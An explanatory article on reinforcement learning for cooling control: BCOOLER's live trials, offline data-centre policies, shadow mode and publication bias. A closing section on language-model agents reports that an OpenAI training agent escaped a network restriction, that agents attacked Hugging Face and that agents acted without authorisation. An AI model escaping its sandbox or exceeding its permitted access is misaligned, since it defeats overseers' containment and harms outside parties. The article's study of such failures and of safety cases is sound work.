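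To detect this problem without live tests, the engineers wrote checks based on expert knowledge and past data. For example, running two chillers (the machines that cool the water) uses more energy than running one when demand is low, but less when demand is high. Each check took a recorded situation, changed one setting and compared the effect the model predicted with the one the engineers expected. The average result over many checks became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The checks use none of the evaluation budget, but they can only test relationships the engineers already know about.

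BCOOLER's critic predicts average energy use over a short period and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements will reach. It trains on recorded outcomes, so it also avoids a common problem of offline training, in which errors in the estimates for untried actions enter the training targets. The agent still has to choose among as many as 100,000 possible actions, and the one with the best estimate may simply have the largest error.

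All the candidate actions satisfy 59 limits on the settings themselves, so these limits hold even if the critic is wrong. Limits on sensor readings depend on what the plant does next, and BCOOLER can only predict whether an action will meet them. It uses several networks, trained from different starting weights, and keeps an action only if

$$\mu_c+\alpha\sigma_c\le u,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the networks' average prediction for a reading, $\sigma_c$ measures how much they disagree, $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution and $u$ is the upper limit. Among the remaining actions, the agent usually picks the one with the lowest $\mu_E+\alpha\sigma_E$, where $E$ is energy use. Occasionally it explores, and then it favours actions with a low $\mu_E-\alpha\sigma_E$.

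In this invented example, $\alpha$ is 1 and the water must stay at or below 7 °C.

| Action | Predicted temperature plus disagreement | Predicted energy and disagreement | Score for normal operation (lower is better) | Score for exploration (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual setting | 6.4 + 0.1 = 6.5 °C | 100 ± 2 | **102** | 98 |
| Less familiar setting | 6.5 + 0.3 = 6.8 °C | 97 ± 8 | 105 | **89** |
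| Unfamiliar setting | 6.8 + 0.5 = 7.3 °C | 90 ± 10 | Rejected | Rejected |

Uncertainty about energy counts against an action in normal operation but in its favour during exploration, while uncertainty about temperature always counts against it. This is a sensible way to explore, but it relies on the networks disagreeing when they are wrong. If they all fail to capture an action's effect, they may make the same wrong prediction, and the safety margin almost disappears.

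Engineers wrote rules for how many chillers to run instead of having BCOOLER learn this. They did so because the chillers could switch on or off at most once every two hours, and BCOOLER's main model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A hospital would need similar rules for a valve setting that could freeze a coil eight hours later.

The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change BCOOLER's actions before they reached the equipment or switch back to the rule-based controller. The engineers discovered some problems only during operation. Conflicting limits sometimes left BCOOLER with no permitted action, and the engineers had to work with Trane to relax them. They found some data faults only after noticing that the building management system had removed BCOOLER from control.

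### Learning from its own data

The engineers retrained the model in daily batches, rather than after every action, on all the data collected so far, including data from BCOOLER's exploratory actions in the live plant. Retraining also helped the agent adapt to changes in the plant. Sensors drifted until someone recalibrated them, and chillers lost efficiency as dirt and mineral deposits built up, then recovered after cleaning. A frozen policy avoids the risks of learning but can't adapt to such changes.

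Later, the engineers trained only on BCOOLER's own data, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. The model could not use the old data to separate the effect of the number of condenser water pumps from other influences on energy use. In the simulations by Li, Ni and colleagues, by contrast, keeping logged data in the training batches stabilised the critic. BCOOLER may have needed the old data less because its training targets didn't depend on the critic's estimates. Dropping the old data could still remove the only examples of a rare event.

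The agent had to learn quickly because the facility manager expected it to match the old controller within a few weeks. It collected about 300 examples on each day that it ran the plant. Running the plant on alternate days, it could make about 13,000 decisions in three months.

### Savings of 9 and 13 per cent

BCOOLER and the old controller ran each building's plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy in one building and 13 per cent in the other.

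Alternating between the two controllers gives stronger evidence than a comparison with the previous year, because both controllers faced similar weather and used the same equipment. The engineers had also tuned the old controller before the trials, which made it harder to outperform. The old controller ran about half the time, but the schedule did not provide a checkpointed guarantee like the one Garcelon and colleagues proved for bandits.

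Average savings can hide poor performance at the start of live learning. If energy use rose by 13 per cent in the first of 13 equally weighted weeks and fell by 15.2 per cent in each of the others, the average saving would still be 13 per cent. In the trial that Luo and colleagues plotted, savings grew over time. They suggest that BCOOLER may have learned from more data, but that software fixes or cooler autumn weather may also have helped. The excluded hours leave a further gap in the safety evidence, because problems can arise just after a new controller takes over.

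BCOOLER stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Both controllers committed some violations because the limits were too tight. The trials therefore support the claim that comfort and compliance were similar under the two controllers, but not that BCOOLER operated without violations.

They also can't show which safeguard mattered most, because the engineers changed the model's inputs, the training data, the limits and the rules for choosing actions. Testing each change separately would have meant running two versions long enough to observe both under a range of conditions, which was not feasible in three months.

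### Controllers trained before they take over

In newer reports on data centres, policies learn offline before they control any equipment. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on historical records and used it to control the air-cooling units in a large commercial data centre. They report that the cooling system used 14 to 21 per cent less energy, with no safety or operational violations in 2,000 hours of experiments.

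The log covered a narrow range of behaviour because conventional controllers had produced it. Standard conservative training would have kept the policy close to that behaviour, so Zhan and colleagues built physical knowledge into their model. The model represents how the sensors and cooling units affect one another, and they trained it to favour predictions that stay consistent when it runs time backwards. The policy has to be consistent with both the log and this physical rule.

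Its reward is

$$r=r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n\ln\!\big(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\big)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m\ln\!\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\big).$$

Here $f_m$ and $o_m$ are the fan speed and valve opening of cooling unit $m$, $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor $n$ near the servers, and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving the unit. The limits on these temperatures are $\rho_T$ and $\rho_L$, the $\beta$ values are weights, and $r_0$ keeps the total positive. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so running a fan 10 per cent slower cuts its power by 27 per cent. Before weighting, the temperature penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it.

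The penalty discourages the policy from approaching the limit, but large enough energy savings could still outweigh it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes an alternative that pretrains a policy by imitation and then corrects its unsafe actions. That approach led to far fewer temperature violations than adding penalties to the reward.

Zhan and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to let a policy interact with a real cooling system while it trains, so their results are evidence about using an offline policy, not about online exploration. Engineers could retrain such a policy on newer logs, but that would still be offline training if the policy didn't explore to collect those logs.

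Meta also chose offline training for cooling its data centres. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) attributes this choice to the risk that a policy learned online could cause overheating or breach service requirements. Meta combined historical data from thousands of sensors with simulated data on conditions its data centres had not yet experienced. Simulated data can include dangers missing from the historical data, as long as the simulator represents them correctly.

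The work of Luo and of Zhan suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always need an accurate simulator to succeed, contrary to Rawat's claim in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026). Neither team had a reliable simulator of its plant, but both had other help, including detailed engineering knowledge and existing controllers that worked.

*Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (2026) also uses offline training to design a controller for processor power, because training on a live system can disturb it and make it less reliable.

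*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a gradual route to live control but doesn't report a completed deployment. After simulation and hardware tests, the policy would run in *shadow mode*, receiving live sensor data and recording its decisions while the existing system stays in control. Operators would then give it supervised control of a small, non-critical part of the plant. In shadow mode, operators can spot a bad sensor feed or an absurd decision without risk, but they can't see what would follow from a decision that differs from the existing controller's, because it is never carried out.

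### Failure rates and selective publication

The 2,000 hours that Zhan and colleagues reported amount to about 83 days. Violations could still occur on as many as 3.5 per cent of days, or about 13 days a year, by the same calculation as for the robot trials. That calculation treats each day as independent, but consecutive days often have similar weather and workloads, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The trial does show that an offline policy can run a commercial cooling system and save energy.

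The production trial also can't show how much the physical model contributed. Because safety violations are unacceptable in commercial data centres, Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others in a small test facility with 22 servers and one cooling unit. The method that works best there may not be the best in a room with 11 cooling units that affect one another.

Published reports probably make learning controllers look better than they are. Suppose ten operators try one. Three save 15 per cent, four save nothing, and three stop after a dangerous incident. If only the first three publish, readers see savings of 15 per cent and no incidents, even though the seven completed trials saved about 6 per cent on average.

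Nobody knows how many unsuccessful trials have gone unpublished, but operators have commercial reasons to keep them private. Luo and colleagues, who worked for the companies that ran their trials, did report conflicting limits and sensor faults, and those reports are useful to other engineers. But a company that abandons a project has less reason to write a paper about it.

Independent checks are also difficult. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that researchers criticised Google's 2016 claim of a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Zhan and colleagues published their study at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference, which answers the first criticism, but other researchers still can't repeat the experiment without access to a commercial data centre.

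### Language-model agents

A language-model agent uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. Its developers first train a model to predict recorded text, then let it attempt tasks and reinforce the behaviour that scores well. Many add a penalty for departing from the starting model, as ANCHOR does, although here the penalty's weight $\beta$ need not fall to zero. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the new model's probability of giving that response divided by the starting model's. If the new model is 20 times as likely to give it and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3. The penalty helps keep the model's language intact and makes it harder for the model to exploit errors in the scoring.

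The comparison with offline reinforcement learning fails in important ways. A hospital's log records what an accepted controller did in that building and what happened next. Recorded text mostly comes without rewards or costs, so training a model to predict it produces neither a pessimistic critic nor a baseline policy with a proven record of using tools safely. The penalty measures how unusual a response is, not how much harm it could do. The hospital's policy also acts in the real world from its first live action, whereas agents normally train in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep their mistakes from affecting anything outside.

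In September 2026, an agent in a training run at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got past a network restriction and gained limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). About a month earlier, it had announced stricter isolation and monitoring and a two-week pause in some training, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model continues. Ideally, this documentation would become a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear,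 Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. A training run is far easier to stop than a hospital's heating, and OpenAI's guidelines include live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

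OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had first used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company introduced safety cases, trained frontier models without live internet access and required a safety review before each new stage. Outside evidence is more limited. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported in October that a pilot review had found several further weaknesses. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about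 unauthorised activity by its agents. The problem therefore extends beyond one training run, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many runs took place and how much the agents did in them.
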